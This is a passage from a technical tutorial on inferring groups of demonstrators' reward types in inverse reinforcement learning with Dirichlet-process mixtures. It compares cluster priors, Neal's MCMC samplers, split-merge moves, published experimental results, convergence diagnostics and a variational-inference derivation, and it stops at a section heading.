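The larger practical difference is in group sizes. With $\lambda = 1$ and 50 demonstrators in two groups, every pair of group sizes from 1 and 49 to 49 and 1 is equally likely. The chance that one group has a single member falls from 23% to 4%, and the chance that the smaller group has at most five members falls from 53% to 20%.

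A flat prior on $K$ is not neutral, however. Greve, Grün and colleagues (2020) compared published defaults at $n = 100$ in *Spying on the prior of the number of data clusters*. An MFM with $\lambda = 1$ and $K$ uniform from 1 to 30 had a prior mean of 13.0 clusters and a 3% probability of just one cluster. A DP with $\alpha = 1/3$ had a prior mean of 2.6 clusters and a 19% probability of just one. Two analysts using different published defaults could therefore start with very different expectations about the same demonstrators.

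### Where the size bias comes from

The CRP, the Pitman–Yor process and the MFM all favor larger groups. *Why the Rich Get Richer?* (Lee and Sang, 2022) traces this to two assumptions they share. The first is that a partition's probability is a product of one factor for the number of groups and one for the size of each group. The second is that removing the last demonstrator from the model for $n$ demonstrators gives exactly the model for $n-1$ (projectivity). Under both assumptions, the weight for joining a group must be its size minus a constant. The constant is 0 for the CRP, $d$ for Pitman–Yor and $-\lambda$ for the MFM, so the weight always rises with size.

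As $\lambda$ grows, differences in group size matter less, and in the limit all partitions with the same number of groups are equally probable. Lee and Sang suggest this limit as a neutral prior. To favor evenly sized groups more strongly than that, an analyst must give up one of the assumptions. Without projectivity, the prior for the current demonstrators would change whenever another joined the study. Lee and Sang think this matters little if the only aim is to group the demonstrators already observed, but it is awkward if the model must later place new ones.

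Two other proposals give up exchangeability, so the order of the demonstrators matters. In the uniform process, a new demonstrator joins each existing group with equal probability, $1/(K_+ + \alpha)$, and starts a new one with probability $\alpha/(K_+ + \alpha)$. The expected number of groups then grows like $\sqrt{2\alpha n}$. When Wallach and colleagues clustered 1,000 patent abstracts, the uniform process predicted 200 further abstracts better than the DP at every value of $\alpha$ they tried. It also produced more clusters. Reordering the abstracts changed a partition's prior probability much less than switching between sampled partitions did. This is good evidence that the uniform process can predict text better, but the patents had no true number of groups to compare with its count.

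*Reducing over-clustering via the powered Chinese restaurant process* (Lu, Li and Dunson, 2018) does the opposite, raising each group's size to a power $q$ slightly above 1. This makes observations even more likely to join large groups and tends to remove tiny ones. In a simulation with three overlapping groups and 2,000 observations, the average count was 5.8 for the CRP with $\alpha = 1$ and 3.5 for the powered version. Lowering the CRP's $\alpha$ to match the true count reduced its average only to 4.0. But the powered rule also penalizes small groups of demonstrators that are real. Lu and colleagues choose $q$ by cross-validation with a loss based on distances from cluster means, so an IRL version would need another loss, such as one based on the likelihood of held-out trajectories. *Powered Dirichlet Process for Controlling the Importance of "Rich-Get-Richer" Prior Assumptions* (2021)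 uses one formula for the whole range, in which a power of 0 gives the uniform process and a power of 1 gives the DP.

The table shows each rule applied to the groups of 30, 15 and 5. The MFM has $\lambda = 1$ and a geometric prior on $K$ with mean 10. The counts for the uniform process come from the square-root formula.

| Rule | Join 30 | Join 15 | Join 5 | New type | Mean count, n = 100 | Mean count, n = 1,000 |
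|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP, α = 1 | 58.8% | 29.4% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pitman–Yor, d = 0.5, θ = 1 | 57.8% | 28.4% | 8.8% | 4.9% | 20.7 | 69 |
| MFM | 58.2% | 30.1% | 11.3% | 0.4% | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Uniform process, α = 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | about 14 | about 45 |
| Powered CRP, α = 1, q = 1.1 | 61.4% | 28.6% | 8.5% | 1.5% | below 5.2 | below 7.5 |

The MFM has the lowest chance of a new type here even though its mean count at $n = 100$ is higher than the CRP's. The MFM assumes a finite $K$, so seeing only three groups among 50 people is evidence that few others exist. Under the CRP, the chance of a new type depends only on how many people came before.

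For most studies of reward types, a CRP with a prior on $\alpha$ is a sensible start, with an MFM as the comparison. If the groups are likely to be of similar size, the MFM is the better starting point. The order-dependent rules are harder to justify because demonstrators usually have no natural order, so two analysts could sort the same people differently and get different answers.

### A wide base distribution penalizes new types

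The count also depends on the base distribution $G_0$, which looks as if it concerned only the rewards. Let $m(X)$ be the marginal likelihood of trajectories $X$ under one shared reward. For two demonstrators, the posterior odds of two types against one are

$$\alpha \times \frac{m(X_1)\, m(X_2)}{m(X_1, X_2)}.$$

The numerator averages over $G_0$ twice and the denominator only once. If $G_0$ is very wide, most of the rewards in each average fit the demonstrations badly, so the second type carries an extra penalty.

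The two-lane example makes this concrete. One driver keeps left in 8 choices out of 10 and the other keeps right in 8 out of 10. With $\eta = 1$ and the best-fitting reward for each grouping, two types explain the choices 47 times as well as one. Now let the difference in reward between left and right have a normal base distribution with mean zero, and set $\alpha = 1$. The result depends on the standard deviation:

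| Standard deviation of the reward difference | Odds of two types against one | Probability of two types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.71 to 1 | 42% |

The same 20 choices support two types at a standard deviation of 2 and slightly favor one type at 100. A standard deviation of 100 implies that nearly all drivers have overwhelming preferences, though it may look uninformative. Only 4% of drivers drawn from that distribution would choose their less favored lane as often as once in 100 choices, and both of these drivers did so twice in ten. A standard deviation of 0.1 is so narrow that it rules out preferences strong enough to separate the drivers, so the data can barely affect the odds.

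Once the distribution is wide, making it ten times wider divides the odds of an extra type by about ten. A larger $\alpha$ can compensate in this example, since $\alpha = 10$ with a standard deviation of 100 gives nearly the same odds as $\alpha = 1$ with a standard deviation of 10. The penalty applies separately to each reward weight that the data inform, so with the six features of the highway simulator, a tenfold increase in every standard deviation could divide the odds by up to a million. Jing, Papathomas and Liverani (2022), in *Variance matrix priors for Dirichlet process mixture models with Gaussian kernels*, found a related pattern in ordinary clustering, where the prior on each cluster's variance mattered more as the number of dimensions rose toward 20.

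In IRL, the width can only be interpreted together with the rationality parameter $\eta$, since doubling either has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward difference that lasts forever becomes ten times as large in the Q-values, so a standard deviation that gives plausible behavior in a one-step choice can make demonstrators almost perfectly consistent in a long task.

### Simulating from the prior

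These effects are hard to judge from the parameters alone, so it is best to generate artificial demonstrators from the prior and look at them before fitting the model. For a study of 50 drivers, the steps are:

1. Decide whether the labels belong to people or trajectories, which fixes $n$. Write down how many types would be unsurprising, and why, before looking at the data. For example, an analyst might expect about five types and regard anything from 1 to 11 as possible.
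2. Choose a prior for $\alpha$ that matches. The Gamma distribution with shape 1.41 and rate 1.08 does so here. Lee's R package DPprior finds such priors, and Greve and colleagues' package fipp computes the distribution of the count for the DP and the MFM.
3. Draw $\alpha$, seat 50 drivers by the CRP, and record the number of groups, the size of the largest and the number of people on their own. Repeat this several thousand times. If one group holds most of the drivers too often, try an MFM.
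4. For each group in a few hundred of these draws, draw a reward from $G_0$, solve the MDP and generate trajectories as long as the real ones with the chosen $\eta$. Check how often the drivers take their best action and whether different rewards lead to visibly different driving. If nearly everyone behaves perfectly, reduce the width of $G_0$. If nearly everyone behaves at random, increase it.
5. Vary the width of $G_0$ by a factor of two or three in each direction and keep the versions whose simulated behavior is still plausible. Add at least one other prior on the grouping. Lee advises choosing the alternatives before fitting and reporting the posterior mean count and the probability of a single cluster under each. If the count changes a good deal among priors that all produced believable drivers, report the range instead of a single number.

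## Sampling the types and their rewards with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Given the priors, Bayes' rule determines the posterior over groupings and rewards, but there are too many groupings to list, and each has a continuous range of possible rewards. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) therefore approximates the posterior by sampling. It starts from a grouping with one reward per cluster and repeatedly makes random changes. The rules for these changes ensure that, in the long run, the chain visits each state in proportion to its posterior probability. If 70% of the visited states have three clusters, the estimated posterior probability of three clusters is 70%.

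### Why planning makes the model non-conjugate

The usual way to update a label is Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown from its distribution given all the others. Take $n$ demonstrators with one label each (the same rules work for trajectories), and let $n_{-i,k}$ be the number of people other than $i$ in cluster $k$. The probabilities for $i$'s new label are

$$P(c_i = k \mid \text{rest}) \propto n_{-i,k}\, P(X_i \mid r_k, \eta), \qquad P(c_i = \text{new} \mid \text{rest}) \propto \alpha \int P(X_i \mid r, \eta)\, dG_0(r).$$

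The integral is the marginal likelihood of $i$'s data. It has a closed form in a conjugate model, such as one with a Dirichlet prior on the probabilities of a fixed list of answers.

Planning rules out such a formula for rewards. The Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward weights, but the best policy depends on the reward, so $Q^*$ is the maximum of many linear functions, with a kink wherever the best policy changes. The denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood is also enough by itself to prevent a closed form under a normal prior, even in the two-lane example, which needs no planning. The integral in that example is over a single number, so a computer can evaluate it numerically in an instant. The highway simulator has six features, so a grid of ten values per weight would require solving a million MDPs.

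Drawing a few rewards from $G_0$ and averaging their likelihoods can make the chain converge to the wrong distribution, as Neal explains. One person's data usually rule out most rewards, so a few random draws may include none that fit, and new clusters open too rarely. When a cluster does open with a good reward, the next update discards that reward and draws new ones at random, so the cluster will probably disappear. The resulting distribution probably has too few small clusters.

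### Neal's Algorithm 5

Algorithm 5 avoids the integral by proposing a label and then accepting or rejecting it, a procedure known as Metropolis–Hastings. One sweep, meaning one pass through all the labels and rewards, goes as follows:

1. For demonstrator $i$, draw a candidate label from the CRP as if $i$ were the last to arrive.
2. If the candidate is a new cluster, draw its reward from $G_0$ and solve the MDP for that reward.
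3. Accept the candidate with probability $\min\{1,\, P(X_i \mid r_{\text{candidate}}, \eta)/P(X_i \mid r_{\text{current}}, \eta)\}$. Otherwise keep the current label.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 $R$ times for $i$, then go on to the next demonstrator.
5. After the last demonstrator, update each cluster's reward by any MCMC step that is valid for a single reward, using the data of all its members.

The CRP probabilities do not appear in step 3 because the proposals already follow them. This also means that most proposals are for large clusters and few are for new ones. With $\alpha = 1$, $R = 1$ and 100 demonstrators, the algorithm proposes a new type for each demonstrator with probability 1 in 100, or about one new type per sweep.

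### Neal's Algorithm 8

Algorithm 8 compares all the existing clusters at once with a few temporary candidates, called auxiliary rewards. With $L$ of them, the update for demonstrator $i$ is:

1. Take $i$ out of their cluster. If others remain in it, draw $L$ auxiliary rewards from $G_0$. If $i$ was alone, keep $i$'s current reward as one auxiliary reward and draw the other $L-1$.
2. Compute the likelihood of $i$'s data under every existing and auxiliary reward.
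3. Draw the new label with probability proportional to $n_{-i,k}\,P(X_i \mid r_k, \eta)$ for an existing cluster and $(\alpha/L)\,P(X_i \mid r, \eta)$ for an auxiliary reward $r$.
4. Discard every reward that now has no members.

The reward updates then follow as in Algorithm 5. Keeping a lone demonstrator's reward in step 1 corrects the shortcut above. Neal shows that the method targets the exact posterior for any $L$.

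Suppose a driver in the two-lane problem kept left in 8 of 10 choices. Three other drivers form a left-lane cluster and one forms a right-lane cluster. With $\alpha = 1$ and $L = 2$, the algorithm draws auxiliary reward differences of 1.2 and −0.5.

| Option | Reward difference (left minus right) | Prior weight | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-lane cluster | 2 | 3 | 0.0051 | 82.2% |
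| Right-lane cluster | −2 | 1 | 0.00000003 | under 0.001% |
| New cluster, first draw | 1.2 | 1/2 | 0.0065 | 17.4% |
| New cluster, second draw | −0.5 | 1/2 | 0.0002 | 0.4% |

The first auxiliary reward fits this driver slightly better than the left-lane reward, but the left-lane cluster is the more likely choice because it already has three members.

Neal compared the algorithms by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to nine numbers. He measured the autocorrelation time of the cluster count, which is roughly how many successive states give as much information as one independent draw. It was 8.1 for Algorithm 5 with $R = 4$, and 5.2, 3.7 and 2.0 for Algorithm 8 with 1, 2 and 30 auxiliary values. Each iteration took more than four times as long with 30 values as with two, so two gave the most information per second. The best number of auxiliary values may be different in IRL, where each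 auxiliary reward requires solving an MDP.

### Choi and Kim's gradient-guided sampler

Choi and Kim update the labels by Algorithm 5 with $R = 1$. For the rewards, they use the gradient of the posterior to propose changes that are likely to improve the fit. Let $f(r_k)$ be the unnormalized posterior of cluster $k$'s reward, which is its prior density times the likelihood of its members' trajectories. The proposal moves a short way uphill on $\log f$ and adds noise:

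$$r_k^* = r_k + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla \log f(r_k) + \tau\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\tau$ sets the step size. This is a Langevin proposal. The sampler accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{f(r_k^*)\, g(r_k^*, r_k)}{f(r_k)\, g(r_k, r_k^*)}\right\}, \qquad g(x,y) \propto \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\left\lVert y - x - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla\log f(x)\right\rVert^2\right\}.$$

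Here $g(x,y)$ is the density of proposing $y$ from $x$. The ratio corrects for the fact that uphill moves are easier to propose than the moves back. (The paper's formula for $g$ has $x$ and $y$ the wrong way round in the difference, which matters to anyone coding it from the page.)

The gradient has a simple interpretation when the reward is linear in features. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, so that $Q^*(s,a) = r \cdot \psi(s,a)$. Away from the kinks, where the optimal policy stays the same under small changes in $r$,

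$$\nabla \log f(r_k) = \eta \sum_{(s,a)} \Big[\psi(s,a) - \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, r_k, \eta)\, \psi(s,a')\Big] - \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma^2},$$

with the outer sum over all the steps in the cluster's trajectories. A feature's weight tends to rise when the demonstrators' actions lead to more of that feature than the current reward predicts.

Suppose a cluster of left-lane drivers made 35 left choices out of 40 and its current reward difference is 1. The expected number of left choices at that reward is 29.2, and a normal prior with standard deviation 2 subtracts 0.25, so the gradient is 35 − 29.2 − 0.25, or about 5.5. With $\tau = 0.3$, the gradient moves the center of the proposal from 1 to 1.25, closer to the best-fitting value of 1.95.

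### The cost of planning

The sampler must run a planner, a program that solves the MDP, on every new reward before it can compute a likelihood. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this step as part of ordinary Bayesian IRL, which has only one reward. With a mixture, the sampler must also run the planner for types that it tries and discards.

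With 100 demonstrators, three auxiliary rewards for each, and four types with ten reward updates each, one sweep of Algorithm 8 needs $100 \times 3 + 4 \times 10 = 340$ planner calls if the program stores the Q-values of the four current types. It needs another 400 if the program recomputes those Q-values for every demonstrator. The table compares this with settings that need fewer planner calls, all with stored Q-values and $\alpha = 1$.

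| Sampler | Calls for possible new types | Calls for reward updates | Total per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 8, three auxiliary rewards, ten updates per type | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Algorithm 8, one auxiliary reward, ten updates per type | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Algorithm 5 with R = 1, ten updates per type | about 1 | 40 | about 41 |
| Choi and Kim's sampler, one update per type | about 1 | 4 | about 5 |

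A sweep of Algorithm 5 takes less computation than a sweep of Algorithm 8 because it tests about one possible new reward instead of 300. The computation per candidate is the same. If each call takes 10 milliseconds, 10,000 sweeps of Algorithm 8 at the first setting take more than nine hours. Most of that work is easy to spread over many processors, because auxiliary rewards are drawn from $G_0$ regardless of the chain's state. A program can solve thousands of them in advance, as long as it uses each draw only once.

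Planning also gets slower as the MDP grows. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) timed Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler on grids with one reward to infer. The sampler took 0.86 seconds per effectively independent sample with 9 states and 246 seconds with 144. On the larger grid, a version guided by gradients took 18 seconds, and the paper's own method, ValueWalk, took 0.77 seconds. ValueWalk needs no planner because it proposes Q-values and uses the Bellman equation to calculate the reward that would produce them.

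ValueWalk would help less in a mixture. It could speed up the 40 planner calls for reward updates, but the 300 auxiliary draws start as rewards, so they still need planning. It also relies on having as many reward parameters as Q-values. With six feature weights, most sets of Q-values correspond to no reward the model allows.

### Slow mixing and split-merge moves

A chain mixes slowly when it takes a long time to move between the probable states. Both of Neal's algorithms are prone to this because they move one demonstrator at a time. If a cluster contains two real types, they can separate only if one demonstrator first moves to a new cluster, whose reward is a random draw from $G_0$, and the others of that type follow one by one. If a reward is useful only when each of its six weights falls in a range with prior probability 1/5, only one draw in 15,625 is useful. At one attempt per sweep,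 the sampler would take about 15,600 sweeps on average to propose a useful reward. Algorithm 8 with 300 draws per sweep would need about 52 sweeps, but the same total number of planner calls.

Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, move whole groups at once:

1. Pick two demonstrators at random. If they share a cluster, propose to split it. If not, propose to merge their two clusters.
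2. Build a starting point for a split. Put the two people in separate clusters, divide the other members between them at random, and draw two rewards from $G_0$. Then run a few Gibbs passes that move members only between these two clusters and update only their rewards.
3. Build a starting point for a merge by drawing one reward from $G_0$ and updating it several times on everyone's data.
4. From the starting point that matches the proposal, make one final pass and record its probability density. The result is the proposed state.
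5. From the other starting point, calculate the density of getting back to the current state. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which uses both densities along with the prior and the likelihood.

In the acceptance rule, splitting a cluster of $n_k$ people into groups of $a$ and $b$ multiplies the prior probability of the grouping by $\alpha(a-1)!(b-1)!/(n_k-1)!$. For 20 drivers split into two groups of ten, with $\alpha = 1$, this factor is about one in a million. The final grouping can easily fit the data well enough to overcome that penalty, but a chain that moves one driver at a time may have to pass through many groupings that are less probable.

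Jain and Neal tested the split-merge sampler on six body measurements of 74 beetles from three species. When all the beetles started in one cluster, Algorithm 8 with three auxiliary values left them there for all 5,000 iterations. The split-merge sampler found three clusters of the right sizes within 20 iterations, with similar computing time per iteration. With a prior closer to the data, Algorithm 8 found the three species almost immediately but then got stuck in a less probable state with two clusters. In a simulation with overlapping groups, the best results came from combining split-merge moves with ordinary Gibbs sweeps, which correct the labels of individual observations.

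The method cannot be applied directly to rewards. In the final pass, Jain and Neal draw each parameter from its exact distribution given the rest, so they can calculate the density of the draw. The Boltzmann likelihood does not give a distribution for the reward that can be used this way. One alternative is to draw the final reward from a normal distribution centered on a gradient step from the starting point, because the density of a normal draw is easy to calculate. With five passes for each starting point, a split proposal would take about 20 planner calls, compared with 340 for a full sweep of Algorithm 8. That would be a good use of computation whenever the number of types is the main result.

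### DPM-BIRL on gridworlds and the highway

Choi and Kim first tested their sampler on an 8-by-8 grid divided into 16 regions, each with its own reward weight. They generated three random reward functions per problem and varied the number of 40-step trajectories per function from 2 to 12. With few trajectories, neither DPM-BIRL nor EM grouped them well or did much better than fitting each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, both beat the separate fits, and DPM-BIRL beat EM whether EM was allowed up to three, six or nine clusters. DPM-BIRL also converged much faster, because each EM iteration runs a complete single-reward IRL fit several times.

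For the highway task, Choi and Kim generated ten data sets, each with three 40-step trajectories from each of the three simulated drivers described earlier. They measured performance by the expected value difference (EVD), which is the value lost under the true reward by acting on the learned reward.

| Method | Average EVD | Average clusters | Data sets with exactly three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
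| Separate Bayesian IRL for each trajectory | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | – |
| EM, at most three clusters | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.20 ± 0.20 | 3 of 10 |
| EM, at most six clusters | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.10 ± 0.18 | 7 of 10 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform base distribution | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 7 of 10 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal base distribution | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the averages and standard errors if each data set gave a whole number of clusters. EM did worst when its limit was the true number of types, since it often converged to a poor solution that merged two drivers. With a limit of six, it found three clusters as often as DPM-BIRL did with a uniform base distribution. EM's average EVD was higher, but with a standard error of 0.57 the difference could be chance. The advantage over separate fits is more convincing and shows that grouping the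 trajectories helped recover the rewards.

This was an easy test for counting types because the three drivers behaved very differently. An analyst can start from the Matlab code that Choi and Kim provide to try the method on a harder case.

### Katupilla and Lakshminath's replication and parallel sampler

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) rebuilt the model on ObjectWorld, a 10-by-10 grid scattered with colored objects. The reward depends on 16 yes-or-no features that encode the colors of the nearest objects. One simulated type liked red and disliked blue, and the other had the opposite preferences. Each supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps.

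With $\alpha = 5$ and a step size of 0.01 for the reward updates, the sampler settled on two clusters after about 250 sweeps. After 500 sweeps, its grouping was perfect, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1.000. The prior mean at these settings is 8.5 clusters, so the data outweighed the prior. The comparison method fitted one reward to all demonstrators and had an ARI of 0, as does any method that puts them all in a single cluster.

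The method recovered the rewards poorly. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and learned weights to length one and measured the distance between them, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. The average was 1.355, worse than the 1.194 of the single-reward method. Some of this error may be harmless. For example, the default grid contained no blue objects, so the weights on blue had no effect on behavior. But the small step size may also have contributed. Over 500 sweeps, random steps of 0.01 would move a weight by only about 0.2, compared with a standard deviation of 1 in the base distribution. A weight could move further if the data strongly favored other values, but the learned rewards may still depend heavily on their initial random draws.

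Katupilla and Lakshminath also varied $\alpha$ and the step size in the two-type problem, with 300 sweeps and one random seed.

| α | Step size | Clusters | ARI | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.458 | 1.054 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.667 | 1.055 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.547 | 1.054 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.547 | 1.161 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.458 | 1.063 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.458 | 1.097 |

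None of these runs ended with two clusters. At $\alpha = 5$ and a step size of 0.01, the main run had reached two clusters by sweep 250, but the run here with the same settings still had three at sweep 300. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needs more sweeps to escape an intermediate state. That is plausible, and it means that one successful run is weak evidence of how often the sampler works. The results for $\alpha = 1$, 3 and 5 were identical, but all three chains could be stuck in the same place, so this does not show that the posterior is insensitive to $\alpha$.

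A third type, which liked black objects and disliked green ones, made the task much harder. The ARI was 0.58 on the default grid and 0.48 on one with red, blue and black objects. The paper is inconsistent about these runs, stating that the sampler found three clusters in all of them, but also that on the second grid the chain had three clusters only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then kept merging two types. So at least that run did not recover the correct number of types. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the low scores to types that behave alike, not to the sampler. Similar behavior probably contributed, but without several long chains from different starting points, slow mixing remains a possible cause.

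They also call their sampler "collapsed", which usually means that a sampler integrates out some unknowns. Theirs integrates out the population shares but keeps an explicit reward for every cluster, so it is not collapsed in the sense of Neal's Algorithm 3, which tracks only the labels. Their label update matches Algorithm 8 with one auxiliary reward, provided that a trajectory alone in its cluster keeps its current reward as the candidate. The paper's formula omits that condition, and without it the sampler would have the wrong long-run distribution.

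The 20 trajectories were divided among several processors to save time. Each processor ran a sweep on its own share, and the program then combined clusters whose reward weights agreed to within $10^{-6}$. The table shows the results after 100 sweeps.

| Workers | Time (seconds) | Speedup | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
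| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The workers changed their copies of each reward independently, in random steps thousands of times larger than the tolerance for matching them. Copies of the same cluster's reward therefore stopped matching, and the program counted them as different types. With 16 workers, it reported 16 to 18 types for 20 trajectories.

Katupilla and Lakshminath propose to update all the rewards in one place, which would remove this fault. But they also wrongly treat the labels as independent once the rewards are known. In their sampler, each label also depends on how many other trajectories are in each cluster, so workers that update labels at the same time use outdated counts. *Sampling from Dirichlet process mixture models with unknown concentration parameter* (Hastie, Liverani and Richardson, 2013) keeps the population shares in the model. The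 labels are independent given the shares and the rewards, so workers can update them in parallel. *Parallel Sampling of DP Mixture Models using Sub-Clusters Splits* (Chang) also preserves the correct posterior. It keeps two sub-clusters inside every cluster so that there is always a plausible split to propose.

### Checking convergence

A steady type count is weak evidence of convergence, since a stuck chain also produces one. Hastie and colleagues found this with health data on 2,639 people. Chains that started with fewer than 20 clusters stayed in regions of lower posterior probability, even after 50,000 sweeps of burn-in (early states that the analyst discards) and 100,000 more. The posterior for $\alpha$ settled only when they started with about 50 clusters. Chains on an easy simulated data set agreed wherever they started, so success in simulations does not guarantee success on real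 data. At 340 planner calls per sweep and 10 milliseconds per call, one chain of that length would take nearly six days. An IRL study will often have to make do with shorter chains, which makes the following checks more important:

1. **Test the code on a problem with a known answer.** Five drivers in the two-lane example have only 52 possible groupings, and a computer can evaluate each marginal likelihood numerically. The sampler's frequencies should match the exact posterior. This would expose the mistake of discarding a lone driver's reward.
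2. **Start chains from very different groupings.** Use at least one chain with everyone together and several with more clusters than seem likely. In both Hastie and colleagues' data and the beetle data, one-at-a-time samplers did better when they started with many clusters.
3. **Track quantities that do not depend on cluster labels.** Examples are the type count, the size of the largest cluster, and each person's predicted action in a few important states. "The reward of cluster 2" is a poor choice, because cluster 2 can be a different group from one sweep to the next. A common measure of agreement is $\hat{R}$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and approaches 1 as they agree. Bajgar and colleagues reached 1.01 or less for every reward in their small single-reward problem.
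4. **Compare the groupings themselves.** Two chains can have the same type count and put different people together. *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) recommends recording which pairs share a cluster in each state and plotting how many pairs differ between states. It warns against the common practice of examining only the states with a given number of clusters, which breaks up the chain's path and can hide a problem.
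5. **If chains disagree, find out which one reached more probable groupings.** Hastie and colleagues compare the posterior probability of each chain's groupings after averaging over the other parameters. For rewards this average needs an approximation, such as fitting a normal curve around each cluster's best reward.

*PReMiuM* (2013) describes an R package that makes this last comparison for other Dirichlet process mixtures, and points out that no method can prove convergence. If the chains still give different numbers of types after longer runs and split-merge moves, the analyst should report the different counts instead of averaging them.

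## Fitting the model faster with variational inference and stochastic EM

Much of the computation in MCMC goes to planning for rewards that the sampler then discards. Variational inference avoids most of this work by turning the problem into an optimization. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and adjusts its parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. *Variational Inference for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Blei and Jordan, 2006) derives this method for DP mixtures in general. No published study appears to have applied the full method to a mixture of rewards in IRL, so the derivation below adapts it to reward types and has not been tested experimentally.

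The closest published fit, in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026), uses pairwise comparisons. They simulated a decision maker who compared chemical plant designs and switched between three sets of priorities. The estimated shares of the three sets settled near their true values of 40%, 35% and 25% after about 20 rounds of questions, though the smallest was slightly too low. This model needs no planner because it can score a design directly from its preference weights. In IRL, Bajgar and colleagues and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use variational inference, but without a mixture of types.

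### The approximating family and the bound

Blei and Jordan start from the stick-breaking form of the DP, with break fractions $v_k$ and population shares $\pi_k$. The approximation $q$ keeps only the first $T$ types, where $T$ is the truncation level, by setting $v_T = 1$ so that the last type takes whatever is left of the stick. For $n$ demonstrators, a suitable family is

$$q(v, r, c) = \prod_{k=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{Beta}(v_k; a_k, b_k)\, \prod_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(r_k; m_k, \mathrm{diag}(s_k^2))\, \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Categorical}(c_i; z_{i1},\dots,z_{iT}).$$

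Each type has a mean reward $m_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for each weight, and $z_{ik}$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ has type $k$. The family treats all these unknowns as independent (a mean-field approximation).

The fit maximizes a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood of all the data:

$$\log P(X) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log P(X, c, r, v)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(c, r, v)].$$

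The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. Raising the bound therefore brings $q$ closer to the posterior. For reward types, the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,k} z_{ik}\big(\ell_{ik} + \mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_k] - \log z_{ik}\big) - \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r_k)\,\|\,G_0\big) - \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(v_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,\alpha)\big),$$

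where $\ell_{ik} = \mathbb{E}_q[\log P(X_i \mid r_k, \eta)]$ is the expected log-likelihood of demonstrator $i$'s data under type $k$. The KL terms charge each type for moving its reward and its share away from the prior.

### Updating the labels, sticks and rewards

The algorithm improves one group of parameters at a time and repeats until the bound stops rising.

1. **Labels.** Set $z_{ik}$ proportional to $\exp\{\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_k] + \ell_{ik}\}$. This resembles the E-step of EM, with averages in place of single estimates.
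2. **Sticks.** Set $a_k = 1 + \sum_i z_{ik}$ and $b_k = \alpha + \sum_i \sum_{l>k} z_{il}$. The expected log share is then $\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_k] = \Psi(a_k) - \Psi(a_k+b_k) + \sum_{l<k} [\Psi(b_l) - \Psi(a_l+b_l)]$, where $\Psi$ is the derivative of the log gamma function. For $k = T$, the first two terms drop out.
3. **Rewards.** Adjust $m_k$ and $s_k$ to increase $\sum_i z_{ik}\,\ell_{ik} - \mathrm{KL}(q(r_k)\,\|\,G_0)$.

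For example, with groups of 30, 15 and 5 drivers and $\alpha = 1$, the first stick has a Beta(31, 21) distribution. Its mean is 60%, close to the next driver's 59% chance of joining the largest group under the CRP.

The method also allows a Gamma prior on $\alpha$. If the prior has shape $g_1$ and rate $g_2$, the approximate posterior of $\alpha$ is a Gamma distribution with shape $g_1 + T - 1$ and rate $g_2 - \sum_{k<T} \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-v_k)]$. The stick update then uses the mean of this posterior as the value of $\alpha$.

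The reward update is the only one without a formula. *Variational Inference* (2016) works through a mixture of normal distributions in which every expectation has a closed form, and Blei and Jordan restrict their algorithm to models with similar properties. The Boltzmann likelihood lacks these properties, but a program can estimate $\ell_{ik}$ by drawing standard normal noise $\varepsilon$, setting $r_k = m_k + s_k\varepsilon$ for each weight, solving the MDP for that reward and computing the log-likelihood. The same draw gives a gradient with respect to $m_k$ and $s_k$ if the program can differentiate the planner's output.

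### Gradients through the planner

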